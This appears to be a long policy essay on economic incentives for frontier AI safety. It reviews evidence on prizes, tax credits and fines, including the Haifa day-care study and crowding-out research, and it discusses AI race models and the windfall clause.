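Since chance alone decided who won, this is strong evidence that recognition can keep people at a task. It is weaker evidence for a presidential medal. The Wikipedia award came as a surprise, so the experiment measured how people behave after winning, not how hard they work to win. The newcomers who didn't win probably didn't know they had missed anything. Gallus chose not to randomize the higher levels of the award because people who had tried for one and failed might be discouraged. A medal for three organizations a year would disappoint many more people than it honored. The experiment also tested only whether volunteers kept contributing, not whether they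 would take up a different subject.

The best evidence on prizes announced in advance comes from farm machinery. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) studied the Royal Agricultural Society of England's yearly contests between 1839 and 1939. Inventors entered 15,032 machines and tools, and the judges gave 1,986 awards, some in cash and some as medals. The cash awards averaged about a third of the price of a single winning machine. Offering one more medal in a category raised the number of entrants by about 12 percent, while doubling the prize money raised it by about 7 percent.

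Brunt and colleagues counted patents to find out whether the prizes also led to more invention. The Society could have offered prizes where invention was already booming, so the fairest test is from 1856 to 1872, when it rotated them among three groups of machines on a fixed schedule. In those years, a gold medal raised patents in its category by 12 to 16 percent, while doubling the prize money raised them by less than 1 percent. Over the whole century, the effect on patents was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

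Brunt and colleagues found no sign that inventors switched categories to pursue the prizes. This is encouraging for a government that wants more safety research, but not for one that hopes to draw people away from capability work. Brunt and colleagues also warn that some inventors may have delayed their patents to match the prize schedule. The medals had commercial as well as symbolic value, because winners could use them to sell machines.

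Prizes may be better at attracting newcomers. *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics* (Jin, Ma and Uzzi, 2021) compared topics whose leading scientists won prizes with topics in the same discipline that had grown at the same rate for the previous ten years. Ten years after the prize, the prizewinning topics were gaining 37 percent more new researchers and 47 percent more of the discipline's most-cited scientists. Almost half of the new researchers had never published before.

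Jin and colleagues don't claim that the prizes caused this growth. Judges may be good at spotting topics that would have grown anyway. But if the prizes caused even part of it, an award could help safety research by attracting researchers who haven't yet specialized and so have no field to give up.

Arbel's own evidence is harder to interpret because companies volunteer for the programs it cites, and the ones with good records have the most reason to apply. The Baldrige Award, an American honor for well-run organizations, carries no cash, yet a study commissioned by a government agency estimated its benefits at about 820 times its cost. Members of a workplace safety program get a flag to fly and have about half the usual injury rate for their industries.

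### Paying for work that companies would have done anyway

A company with a safety team could claim a tax credit for what the team already does. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes to prevent this by requiring a company to spend more on AI security research than it did the year before. But frontier developers are growing so fast that a company could meet this condition without changing its plans. Requiring safety to take up a larger share of the research budget would be a better test.

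A credit that covered only the increase would have another problem. Suppose a company's safety budget rises every year. If the company spends an extra $1 million this year, it gets a larger credit now but raises next year's baseline, which reduces next year's credit by the same amount.

If a profit-seeking company gets money for work it would have done anyway, taxpayers lose and the owners gain. A developer that wants to win may instead spend the money on racing, which is worse. Take the leading team in Naudé and Dimitri's race, with the same numbers as before, and suppose it would spend 0.1 on safety whatever the government did. If the team wants to win and has to break even, it can afford 0.37 of other research without a refund and 0.50 if the government refunds the 0.1. It puts the entire refund into the race, along with the extra winnings it now expects. A team that wants profit does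 0.145 of other research in either case and keeps the refund.

The government can avoid much of this by funding universities and independent groups, or by giving a company computing power that only its safety team may use. The company could respond by withdrawing computing power it already gave the team, but if that was only 1 or 2 percent of its total, it has little to withdraw. Making chips cheaper for all of a careful developer's work would be riskier, and *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax* finds a clear case for it only when the developer's rival sees almost no danger.

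### Capability research with a safety label

Arbel thinks the most serious objection to a tax credit is that safety research is hard to tell from capability research. Studies have found that models' scores on many safety tests rise with their general ability, so a company can improve its scores just by building a more capable model. Arbel and Eyal-Cohen would rely on audits. Arbel adds that companies already have strong reasons to invest in capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest subsidy.

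But a company wouldn't need an elaborate scheme to get the government to pay for product development. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell, and an accountant could honestly claim the credit for this work. The abstract of an earlier draft of the tax proposal already criticized "safety-washing" by AI companies (TaxProf Blog, *Eyal & Arbel*, 2025).

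ARI would also require companies to publish their findings, with exceptions for security. Outside researchers could then judge whether the work had much to do with safety. The requirement might also help companies recruit, since the biologists in Stern's survey accepted about a quarter less pay for jobs that let them publish. Managers may like the requirement less, because rivals could read the findings.

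A public leaderboard could have the same problem if its tests mostly measure general ability. Arbel argues that prestige is hard to fake because a company can't top a leaderboard without a real technical achievement, but on such a leaderboard that achievement would be a more capable model. A jury of safety researchers would be harder to fool, although its members would probably know many of the candidates.

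### Can a medal compete with a breakthrough?

A safety award will have little effect on ambitious people if they can get something better elsewhere. *Prestige and Profit* examines several thousand prizes that Britain's Royal Society of Arts offered between 1750 and 1850. The Society at first refused prizes to patented inventions, so inventors had to choose between a prize and a patent. Those with valuable ideas usually chose the patent, and the prizes went to less important work. The Society eventually called its efforts "futile" and began lobbying for better patent laws.

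The farm machinery contests avoided this problem by letting inventors have both a patent and a medal. AI companies could likewise let safety researchers compete for awards while keeping their salaries and shares. Offering both kinds of prestige is harder, because if safety work delays a release, the developer may lose the credit for being first, and a medal would have to make up for that. Geoffrey Hinton and John Jumper both won Nobel Prizes for work that made AI more capable, and no safety award brings comparable esteem.

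A new award can influence a student choosing a subject, or a researcher who already finds safety problems interesting, even if it is less prestigious than a Nobel Prize. It could also gain prestige if winning it required a feat people admired. Brunt and colleagues note that 26 teams together spent more than $100 million trying to win a $10 million prize for private spaceflight, so they can't all have been doing it for the money.

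Spaceflight suits a prize because everyone can see whether a rocket reached space. Some safety problems could suit one too. For example, judges could hide a dangerous behavior in a model and reward the first team to find it. A prize for preventing a rare disaster would be much harder to award, because judges couldn't see whether a team had prevented one.

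## Do fines and payments weaken the wish to be careful?

A subsidy or a fine can change how much developers want to be careful, as well as what carelessness costs them. It can weaken that wish, which economists call crowding out, or strengthen it, which they call crowding in. Crowding out is a greater danger with developers who care little about money, because a fine then does less to make up for the lost carefulness.

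### From blood donors to nuclear waste

In 1970 the British social scientist Richard Titmuss compared the American system of paying for blood with Britain's reliance on unpaid donors. He thought payment attracted people who needed the money and were more likely to carry diseases such as hepatitis, and put off people who had wanted to give (IZA World of Labor, *Incentives for prosocial activities*). Few economists believed him at first. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes (2012), in *Economic Incentives and Social Preferences*, think the doubts were reasonable then, because Titmuss had little hard evidence that payment changed anyone's motives.

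Psychologists soon looked for such evidence in the laboratory. In 1971 Edward Deci reported an experiment in which students worked on puzzles and he paid some of them for each one they solved. Once the payments stopped, those students tended to spend less of their free time on the puzzles than they had before. Deci proposed that people enjoy feeling competent and in charge of what they do, and that a reward can spoil this feeling.

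Deci, Koestner and Ryan (1999), in *A meta-analytic review of experiments examining the effects of extrinsic rewards*, combined 128 studies of this kind. People who had earned a reward for completing a task showed 0.36 standard deviations less interest in it when they could choose freely what to do. That puts the average rewarded person below about 64 percent of the people who got no reward. Praise raised interest by about as much. Tangible rewards tended to reduce interest more in children than in college students, so the effect on experienced engineers could be smaller still. These studies measured enjoyment of a task, which is closer to curiosity than to a sense of duty.

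In the 1990s, the Swiss economist Bruno Frey and Felix Oberholzer-Gee asked Swiss residents whether they would accept a nuclear waste site near their homes. About half said yes, but only about a quarter did when the question included an offer of compensation. However, nobody was paid or had waste stored near their home as a result of the survey, and people may not want to tell an interviewer that money would change their minds.

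### Four ways a fine can backfire

People may become less careful when they learn from a fine that the penalty is smaller than they feared. For example, a director who vaguely worries that a reckless release could get the company shut down may learn that the penalty is $1 million. Benabou and Tirole (2003), in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*, model a related case in which the person offering a reward knows more than the person receiving it. A child who is paid to do homework may infer that homework is unpleasant, or that they aren't good at it. AI developers usually know more about their models than the government does, so they probably won't learn much about the danger from a fine, but they may learn how far the government is prepared to go.

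Payment can also lead people to treat a duty as a transaction. The economist Thomas Schelling worked at the White House in the early 1950s, where the staff often gave up their Saturdays for meetings. "We all knew it was important, and we were important," Schelling told Bowles and Polanía-Reyes. After the president ordered overtime pay for Saturday work, the meetings virtually disappeared. This is one man's memory of events half a century earlier, but ambitious White House staff in prestigious jobs resemble AI researchers more than most experimental subjects do.

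Some people resent being controlled. In 2001 the Boston Fire Department ended unlimited paid sick leave and began docking firefighters' pay for sick days beyond 15. The sick days they claimed rose from 6,432 to 13,431 in a year. In an experiment that Bowles and Polanía-Reyes describe, even children under two helped an adult less often after receiving a toy for helping. The toddlers probably didn't take the toy as an insult, so the reward itself seems to have changed how they felt about helping.

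Finally, money can make it harder to tell why someone behaved well. Bénabou and Tirole (2006), in *Incentives and Prosocial Behavior*, build a model around this problem. In simple form, a person's gain from a good deed is:

*own wish to do it* + *value of any payment* − *cost* + *credit for seeming to care* − *discredit for seeming greedy*

Suppose ten laboratories could each run an expensive voluntary safety test. Four care about safety and run it, and the other six don't. Anyone who sees a laboratory run the test can conclude that it cares. The government then offers $3 million for each test, and four of the other six start testing too, so only half of the laboratories running the test care about safety. If a reputation for caring is worth $10 million to a laboratory, the reputation it gets from testing is now worth $5 million. A laboratory that cares has gained $3 million and lost $5 million,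 so it may stop testing. A fine for skipping the test would weaken the reputation from testing in the same way, because observers couldn't tell whether a laboratory ran the test because it cared about safety or to avoid the fine.

In the same model, a penalty can also strengthen the wish to be careful, which is called crowding in. If nearly everyone behaves well and there are few good excuses for not doing so, people worry mainly about the shame of being an exception. A penalty that persuades most of the remaining laboratories to run the test makes any laboratory that still doesn't run it look worse.

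Fines and payments can make it harder to tell whether a developer is careful out of concern for safety or for money. This matters most for developers who want to be known as responsible. Frontier developers mostly want admiration for what they can build, and observers can judge that without knowing why they built it. A fine for carelessness therefore doesn't reduce the credit they get for a breakthrough.

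### The day-care centers

The best-known evidence comes from *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000), a 20-week study of ten private day-care centers in Haifa, Israel, in 1998. The centers closed at 4 p.m. When parents came late, a teacher had to stay with the children, and the contract specified no penalty.

For the first four weeks Gneezy and Rustichini only counted late arrivals. At the start of the fifth week, six of the ten centers, chosen at random, announced a fine of 10 shekels, or about $2.70, for each child whose parents were at least ten minutes late. The other four never had a fine. The six centers added the fine to the monthly bill, which was normally 1,400 shekels, and dropped it without explanation at the start of the seventeenth week.

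| Average late arrivals per center per week | Before the fine (weeks 1–4) | During the fine (weeks 5–16) | After the fine (weeks 17–20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centers with a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centers without a fine | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Lateness doubled in the centers with a fine and stayed high after the fine ended. The increase was gradual over the first few weeks and occurred in all six centers. With about 34 children at each center, late pick-ups rose from roughly 5 percent of all pick-ups to 10 percent, so most parents still came on time.

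Gneezy and Rustichini offer two main explanations and say they can't tell from their data which is right. The first is that parents inferred from the fine that the owner was lenient and would only charge them a little money for being late. Before the fine, they didn't know what would happen if they were late too often, and the owner might even have expelled their child. Removing the fine didn't make the owner seem any stricter, which would explain why lateness stayed high.

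The second explanation is that the fine changed a social norm. Parents had seen the teacher who stayed behind as generous and felt they shouldn't exploit that. Once lateness had a price, they felt free to buy as much of it as they liked. It was also cheap, since a babysitter charged 15 to 20 shekels an hour. But to explain what happened after the fine ended, this explanation also has to assume that people go on treating something as a commodity even when its price falls to zero.

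The two explanations lead to different advice. If the fine backfired because it showed parents that nothing worse would happen, the remedy is to keep a harsher penalty in reserve. If it backfired because parents stopped feeling guilty, the fine has to come with a reason to feel guilty.

Gneezy and Rustichini (2005), in *The Second Day-Care Center Study*, repeated the experiment in ten centers over 18 weeks, again with a fine of 10 shekels in six of them. They adopted some suggestions from the economist Ariel Rubinstein, and the managers agreed that he could call them to ask about the study. Lateness again rose under the fine, and this time it rose further, by a statistically significant amount, after the fine ended.

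They also recorded how late each family was, and found that the families who had been late most often before the fine increased their lateness the most. This fits better with the idea that families who had always found lateness convenient learned it was cheap than with the idea that fines mainly corrupt the conscientious. If AI companies behaved the same way, a small fine would do the most damage at the least careful laboratories. However, the follow-up is a short note ahead of a promised fuller analysis, and Lancker et al. (2025) find instead that incentives crowd out motivation most among the more generous donors.

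A survey experiment in 2020 failed to reproduce the Haifa result. Online respondents read about a similar day-care center, and some were told that it had introduced a fine. The fine made them less willing to be late, with little sign that it weakened their social motives, and when it ended they went back to their original answers. A parallel survey about honesty in paying income tax had similar results. These answers suggest that a fine doesn't automatically make people think of a duty as something for sale. They don't refute what real parents did over months, because it is easier to say you would be on time than to arrive on time.

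Real parents have also responded to a fine by coming on time more often. Deschamps and Pénin (2014), in *La construction d'une sanction*, studied Asnières-sur-Seine, a French town that began fining late parents at its 32 children's centers in January 2013. Late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013. Parents had helped to design the scheme, and the town justified it by pointing to the trouble that lateness caused staff. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and as a last resort the town could exclude the child.

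Deschamps and Pénin compared one year with the next in a single town, so they can't tell which of these features mattered. The possibility of exclusion is notable because Haifa's fine may have led parents to dismiss that threat.

### How common is crowding out?

Bowles and Polanía-Reyes collected fifty economic experiments, with more than 26,000 participants from 36 countries, that could show whether an incentive changed people's willingness to help others. They sorted the evidence of crowding out by its likely cause:

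- framing, where the incentive suggests that selfish behavior is appropriate, in 49 percent of the studies;
- information about the person imposing the incentive in 29 percent;
- a threat to autonomy in 25 percent;
- lasting changes in what people learn to value in 18 percent.

The categories overlap because one experiment often fits several causes. Crowding in, where an incentive strengthens people's existing motives, appeared in 31 percent of the experiments. These figures don't measure the chance that a new law will backfire, because the experiments were about sharing and cooperation, where people have generous motives that incentives can weaken.

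Fines can make people cooperate less or more, depending on how they are used. In one game, an investor gave money to a partner and could threaten a fine if the partner didn't return enough. When investors used the threat to demand most of the gains, their partners returned much less than the partners of investors who chose not to threaten. When investors demanded only a fair share, the threat made no significant difference. In other games, players spent their own money to punish group members who contributed too little, and those members then contributed more. The punishers had nothing to gain, so the punishment probably looked like honest disapproval.

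An incentive can still work when it crowds out some of people's willingness to contribute. In an experiment with 192 German students, selfish players would have put 25 units into a common fund without a bonus, but the students put in 37. With a large bonus for the top contributor, selfish players would have put in 50, and the students put in 53. The amount they gave beyond self-interest fell from 12 units to 3, but their total contribution rose. A small bonus made no significant difference.

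Bowles and Polanía-Reyes separate the damage done by the existence of an incentive from the damage done by each increase in its size. Suppose a laboratory does 10 units of safety work because its staff want to, the existence of a fine removes 4 of them, and each $1 million in expected fines adds 1 unit. An expected fine of $2 million lowers the total to 8 units, while one of $20 million raises it to 26. Now suppose the director wants prestige so much that each $1 million adds only a quarter of a unit. The expected fine then has to exceed $16 million, instead of $4 million, to raise safety work above the original 10 units. If a laboratory did no voluntary safety work, a fine has none to remove, so any fine increases the total.

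When a fine crowds out good motives, the government may need a larger one. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes compare this to a doctor who finds that a treatment is weaker than expected and has to choose between a higher dose and a different treatment. In the worst case, each increase in the fine makes people less careful overall, so no fine will help.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is more favorable to incentives. IZA World of Labor reports that T-shirts, gift cards and time off work have all increased blood donations without attracting more donors whose blood was unsuitable. When the rewards ended, people didn't give less than they had before the rewards were introduced. Most of the rewards were not cash, so donors may have seen them as thanks. But some of the additional blood came from people who would otherwise have donated at nearby blood drives that offered no reward. A tax credit for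 one kind of safety research could similarly draw researchers away from other kinds.

Recent research doesn't settle the question. *Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined experiments with 2,894 people who make their living from natural resources. Payments increased conservation and, on average, did not reduce voluntary conservation after they stopped. By contrast, *Incentives crowd out voluntary cooperation* (Gächter, Kaiser and Königstein, 2025) found lasting harm to voluntary cooperation in laboratory games between employers and workers. The harm came mostly from lower wages, so incentives may have damaged goodwill partly by making employers less generous.

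In *Incentives and prosocial discomfort* (2026), Steward, Macis and colleagues asked 31 people to accept electric shocks in return for donations to charity. Personal payments made them more willing overall but less responsive to the size of the donation, and payments of about $2 sometimes made them no more willing. If the same applied to AI, a safety bonus might lead researchers to do more safety work but give less weight to how much good each project did. That would be harmful, because work on the most dangerous problems would not always earn a bonus.

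### The wish to be safe and the wish to build

Money could crowd out at least two of AI developers' motives, the wish to be safe and the wish to build. Losing the wish to be safe would do harm. But a researcher who no longer found frontier AI exciting might be happy to work on something else, which might reduce the danger. The evidence on parents and donors concerns motives like the wish to be safe, whereas Deci's puzzle experiments concern something closer to the wish to build.

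| Monetary lever | Wish to be safe | Wish to build |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Could weaken if damages become a routine cost, especially when an insurer pays | Little effect, because the payment depends on harm |
| Fine for breaking a safety rule | Could weaken if the fine is small and unexplained, or strengthen if it expresses disapproval | Little effect, unless inspections take away researchers' freedom |
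| Tax on computing power or sales | Could weaken if developers feel they have paid for the right to take risks | Little effect, because the tax doesn't reward the research |
| Subsidy for safety work | Could weaken by clouding the credit for it | No direct effect |
| Prize for a more capable AI | No direct effect | Could weaken curiosity, but adds a financial reason to build |

These entries are inferences from the mechanisms, since the experiments didn't involve AI laboratories. They suggest that liability, fines, taxes and safety subsidies all affect developers' wish to be safe, but that unfortunately hardly any financial measure would reduce their wish to build. A tax, for example, can make research more expensive without making it less interesting.

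Rewards for building AI are the most likely way to weaken curiosity, and the industry already provides them. If Deci was right, salaries in the millions may have made some researchers less interested in AI for its own sake. They will probably keep working while the money lasts, but a sharp fall in pay could then slow research more than it would have when people worked mainly out of interest. Regulators would gain one advantage if money replaced curiosity as the motive, because people who work for money have more reason to mind a financial penalty. But deliberately paying people more to build dangerous systems would be a strange policy, because it would also get more of those systems built.

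Subsidies for safety research could also weaken researchers' motivation. Many people entered the field because they thought it mattered, even though capability work paid better at the time. When safety jobs pay well, taking one no longer proves that a person cares, so it earns them less credit. But safety researchers can't do much of their work without salaries and computing power, so refusing to fund them could do much more harm than weakening their motivation would.

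The way the government pays developers may matter more than whether it pays them. *Intrinsic motivation and extrinsic incentives jointly predict performance*, a meta-analysis of 40 years of research, found that people's own motivation predicted the quality of their work better than incentives did, while incentives better predicted its quantity. People's own motivation also mattered less when rewards depended directly on performance. A credit for each completed safety test would therefore be a poor way to get someone to notice a danger that nobody had thought to test for. A steady salary would leave that person more room to use their own judgment.

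### Do companies react like parents?

A parent who arrives late has to face the teacher who had to wait, but a company that skips a safety test may never meet the people it endangers. Companies also routinely deal with prices and contracts, so a fine is less likely to turn a personal relationship into a commercial one. Both differences suggest that a fine has less personal obligation to crowd out in a company. However, the person in the company who decides whether to run the test can still feel guilty, proud or resentful.

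Research on environmental law shows that companies respond to fines roughly as economics textbooks predict. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied water pollution by American pulp and paper mills. An additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of this drop came from the regulator's reputation, since other mills responded nearly as strongly as the one fined. Non-monetary sanctions had no detectable effect.

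People seem to have learned opposite things from fines in Haifa and in the paper industry. Parents learned from the day-care fine that the owner was mild, while mills learned from the pollution fines that the regulator was serious. What people learn from a penalty depends on what they expected beforehand. Many AI developers may expect no penalty, in which case even a modest one could make them more careful. But a developer who fears that a serious accident would end the company could infer from the same fine that the consequences are milder, and become less careful.

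Companies also comply for reasons other than fear. In *General Deterrence and Corporate Environmental Behavior*, Thornton, Gunningham and Kagan (2005) surveyed 233 American firms about penalties imposed on other companies. They found that 89 percent could recall a case and 63 percent said they had acted in response. They concluded that most firms were already complying for other reasons, and that news of a penalty mainly reminded them to check their routines and reassured them that obeying the law wasn't foolish. This looks more like penalties strengthening the wish to comply than weakening it, although companies describing their own conduct have an obvious reason to sound law-abiding.

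This evidence is less reassuring for AI laboratories than for paper mills. Inspectors can measure a mill's discharge, but much of AI safety depends on people looking for problems that no rule describes. AI laboratories also compete for the prestige of being first to a discovery, which paper companies don't.

Hospitals may be a better comparison than paper mills, because they employ skilled professionals who often care about more than money. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite a Norwegian policy of fines that was meant to shorten hospital stays but lengthened them. They contrast it with an English policy that improved hospitals' performance by appealing to managers' pride and shame, though the managers could also lose their jobs over bad results. Two policies can't establish a general rule, but they are a reason not to assume that every organization responds as paper mills do.

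The penalties also differ in size. The Haifa day-care fine was about 0.18 percent of an average Israeli's monthly salary. The same share of OpenAI's projected monthly revenue for 2025 would be about $1.9 million. The maximum fine under California's frontier AI law is $1 million, about half that amount, while the European Union's maximum of 3 percent of yearly turnover is proportionally about 200 times the Haifa fine. A company's revenue isn't equivalent to a parent's salary, but the comparison shows that some AI penalties are proportionally about as small as the day-care fine that failed.

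The Haifa result seems unlikely to apply to a penalty of hundreds of millions of dollars. It is a more realistic danger with small fixed fines, and with safety work that depends on the goodwill of individual researchers. If a company responds to a fine by giving its lawyers a checklist, an engineer may start to think that safety is the lawyers' job. The company could then become less likely to notice new risks, even if it passes every required test.

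### Fines that condemn

Gneezy and Rustichini accept that a large enough fine would have made parents arrive on time. In another of their experiments, students who earned a tenth of a shekel for each IQ test question they answered correctly did worse than students who weren't offered payment for answers. A government that can't impose a serious penalty may therefore do better with a clear rule and no fine than with a token fine.

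Rules can influence people even without a penalty. Gächter, Molleman and Nosenzo (2025), in *Why people follow rules*, told online participants to wait at a simulated red light, although waiting cost them about half their earnings and going through it would harm nobody. Between 55 and 70 percent waited. Adding penalties, or a benefit to others, increased compliance further. The sums were tiny compared with what a frontier laboratory loses by waiting a month, but the result shows a weakness of taxes. Because a tax doesn't forbid anything, respect for rules doesn't add to its effect.

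The effect of a penalty also depends on the reason given for it. In 2002 Ireland introduced a small tax on plastic shopping bags after a large publicity campaign about the damage they cause. Within two weeks their use had fallen by 94 percent. Bowles and Polanía-Reyes point out that the Haifa centers gave parents no moral reason for the fine. They add that parents were sometimes late through no fault of their own, whereas shoppers chose to take a bag, and did so in front of other people. A government that wants an AI tax to discourage dangerous research, and not just raise revenue, should say so and explain who the research could hurt.

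Bénabou and Tirole (2026), in *Laws and Norms*, add that the best penalty depends on what people learn from the law. A harsh law can lead people to think that few would behave well without it, which makes good behavior seem less normal, so in that case they favor a softer penalty. If people instead learn how much an activity harms others, they favor a tougher one. The second case fits AI better, because the public, investors and new recruits may know little about the dangers. They would learn from a heavy penalty for hiding a failed safety test that lawmakers consider the offense serious.

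Condemnation that is too harsh can reduce compliance. In *Reintegrative Shaming and Compliance with Regulatory Standards*, Makkai and Braithwaite (1994) found that compliance in Australian nursing homes improved after visits from inspectors who disapproved of failings but treated managers with respect, and got worse after visits from inspectors who treated managers as bad people. An AI regulator could likewise condemn a particular decision without calling the whole company reckless, especially if it needs the company's engineers to report problems.

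It also helps if people accept the penalty as fair. The parents in Asnières had a say in theirs, and Bowles and Polanía-Reyes cite many experiments in which incentives worked well when chosen by the people subject to them. Letting AI companies help write their own penalties is risky, because they have an interest in keeping them small. A regulator could ask engineers which safety failures deserve punishment but set the amounts itself.

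If a government tries a small fine and it fails, the effects may be hard to undo, since lateness remained high after the fine ended in both of the Israeli studies. A regulator that starts with a small fine should announce at the outset that repeated violations will bring much larger fines or a ban. Otherwise companies may conclude, as the parents in Haifa perhaps did, that a small payment is the worst that can happen.

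## What do race models say when part of the prize is prestige?

A developer who wants to be careful may still cut corners if a less careful rival would otherwise win. Several mathematical models show how this happens and what might stop it. In most of them the prize is profit or unspecified, so adding prestige can change their policy implications.

### Capability minus safety

The teams in Naudé and Dimitri's race choose only how much research to do, while in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) teams choose how careful to be. Each team gets a random capability between 0 and a maximum, μ (mu), then picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds a very powerful AI first.

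The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without causing a disaster, so a level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. Armstrong and colleagues call *e* "enmity". A team doesn't care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

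Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 0.5, and both teams know that the leader's capability is 0.2 higher. If the leader chose complete safety, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.8. Its expected payoff would then be almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it let the leader win. The leader therefore has to cut its own safety to 0.4, the level at which the follower no longer gains from overtaking it. The follower would then need to cut its safety to 0.2 to win, for an expected payoff of 0.2, which it can also get by letting the leader win. The more capable team still wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster.

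The formulas in the paper give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability, even its own | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity between teams always makes a disaster more likely, and more teams usually do. Surprisingly, more information does too. Teams that know nothing about their capabilities all choose the same moderate level of safety, but a leader that knows a rival is close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

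There are exceptions. Adding teams can lower the risk if each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has many rivals. With μ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk slightly, from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Knowing everyone's capability can also be safer than knowing only one's own, if enmity is low and the teams are closely matched.

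Nobody knows how much speed a real laboratory gains by skimping on safety, so the percentages aren't forecasts. The model is more useful for showing how prestige changes developers' incentives. Wanting to be first is the same as having high enmity, because someone with that goal gets almost nothing they want if a rival builds AI safely, while someone who wants AI to cure diseases still gets much of what they want.

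Suppose two directors each value a rival's safe success half as much as their own when only money is at stake. Now suppose being first also brings prestige worth three times the money, and the loser gets none of it. If the money from winning is worth 1, winning is now worth 4 and losing to a safe rival is worth 0.5. Enmity, the share of the value of winning that a director loses if the rival succeeds instead, therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.875. If both teams know each other's capabilities, the chance of disaster rises from 23 to 37 percent, even though neither director has become hostile to the other or less afraid of a disaster.

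### Giving away the winnings

Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging teams. Another way is to make winning less lucrative, for example through the windfall clause that Cullen O'Keefe and co-authors proposed in 2020. AI companies that adopt the clause promise to donate a large part of any extremely high profits to good causes.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds such a promise to the race above. A company that loses then still gets something it values, because the winner's profits go to a cause the loser supports instead of to the winner's shareholders. The gap between winning and losing shrinks, so companies have less reason to skimp on safety.

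Suppose two companies have enmity of 0.5 and μ of 2, and each values a donation at 70 percent of an equal profit. If both promise to donate half the winnings, their effective enmity falls to 0.29 and the chance of disaster falls from 23 to 14 percent. If both promise to donate everything, they don't care who wins, so they choose complete safety. Each company's expected payoff also rises by about a fifth, because avoiding a disaster is worth more to it than the profits it gives up.

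Bova and colleagues find that companies have more reason to sign the clause when the race is more dangerous. Most would still prefer to have the clause after learning who was ahead, but a leader who was going to be completely safe anyway would lose by it. The clause could be written to take effect only once every competitor had signed, so nobody would have to go first. It would be harder to guarantee that the winner paid, because a company with such powerful AI might be able to obstruct the courts.

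The result depends on the prize being "divisible and fungible", meaning that the winner can split it up and hand it over. Bova and colleagues say the prize could be profits, market share or economic power. The prestige of having been first doesn't fit this assumption, because the winner can't donate it.

If winning also brings the same prestige as before, worth three times the money, promising to give away all the money lowers enmity only from 0.875 to 0.81, and the chance of disaster only from 37 to 35 percent. Each company's expected payoff rises by about 1 percent instead of a fifth, so the companies also have much less reason to sign. Giving away a fortune might also bring the winner more prestige, which would make winning more attractive.

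### How much danger must a month remove?

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, a November 2026 paper by the economist Li Gan, models the pace of research instead of the level of safety. It covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Three laboratories each decide how much of their computing power to use for capability research. Safety research always gets 5 percent, and the rest goes to serving customers.

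A catastrophe at any laboratory ruins all of them. If there is no catastrophe, each laboratory has a business worth *B*, and one also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Arriving earlier improves a laboratory's chance of winning the prize but doesn't guarantee it, since customers may switch to a later model.

Going slower gives safety researchers more time to learn about controlling each new capability before it arrives, but it also means the world lives with dangerous systems for longer. Gan calls the net reduction in danger from one more month of delay the value of a month. Danger here means the monthly chance of catastrophe added up over the whole period, so a value of 1 percent means that the extra month lowers this sum by 0.01.

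A racing laboratory accepts another month of delay only if the value of the month is at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π

- *N* is the number of laboratories, which is 3.
- *r* is what a laboratory loses by waiting a month for the same reward, which is 0.25 percent.
- κ (kappa) is how much a head start improves the chance of winning. At Gan's value of 0.075, a one-year lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 2.5.
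- π is the prize's share of everything the industry stands to gain, Π/(Π + *NB*). Gan sets Π at 3*B*, which makes π one half.

The first term is 3 × 0.25, or 0.75 percent, which is three times the loss from waiting because each laboratory counts only a third of the danger that its own speed adds. The second term is 0.075 × 2 × 0.5, or 7.5 percent, and comes entirely from the contest for the prize. They add up to a hurdle of about 8.3 percent a month. A single rule for all three laboratories would have a hurdle of only 0.25 percent, because it would include all the danger, and slowing everyone equally doesn't change who wins.

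| | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three laboratories, but speed doesn't affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule for all laboratories | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| One rule that can delay arrival by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
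| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The 69-month figure comes from the rule that would be best for the laboratories themselves. That rule leaves out what the public would gain from earlier AI or lose in a catastrophe.

### How far to trust the 8.3 percent

Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than measuring them. Gan assumed that racing laboratories spend half their computing power on capability research, then chose the value of κ that would make them do so. The 7.5 percent therefore accounts for whatever hurry the other two reasons, impatience and ignoring part of the danger, don't explain. If real laboratories raced this fast because of prestige, national rivalry or overconfidence, the same method would attribute it all to the commercial prize.

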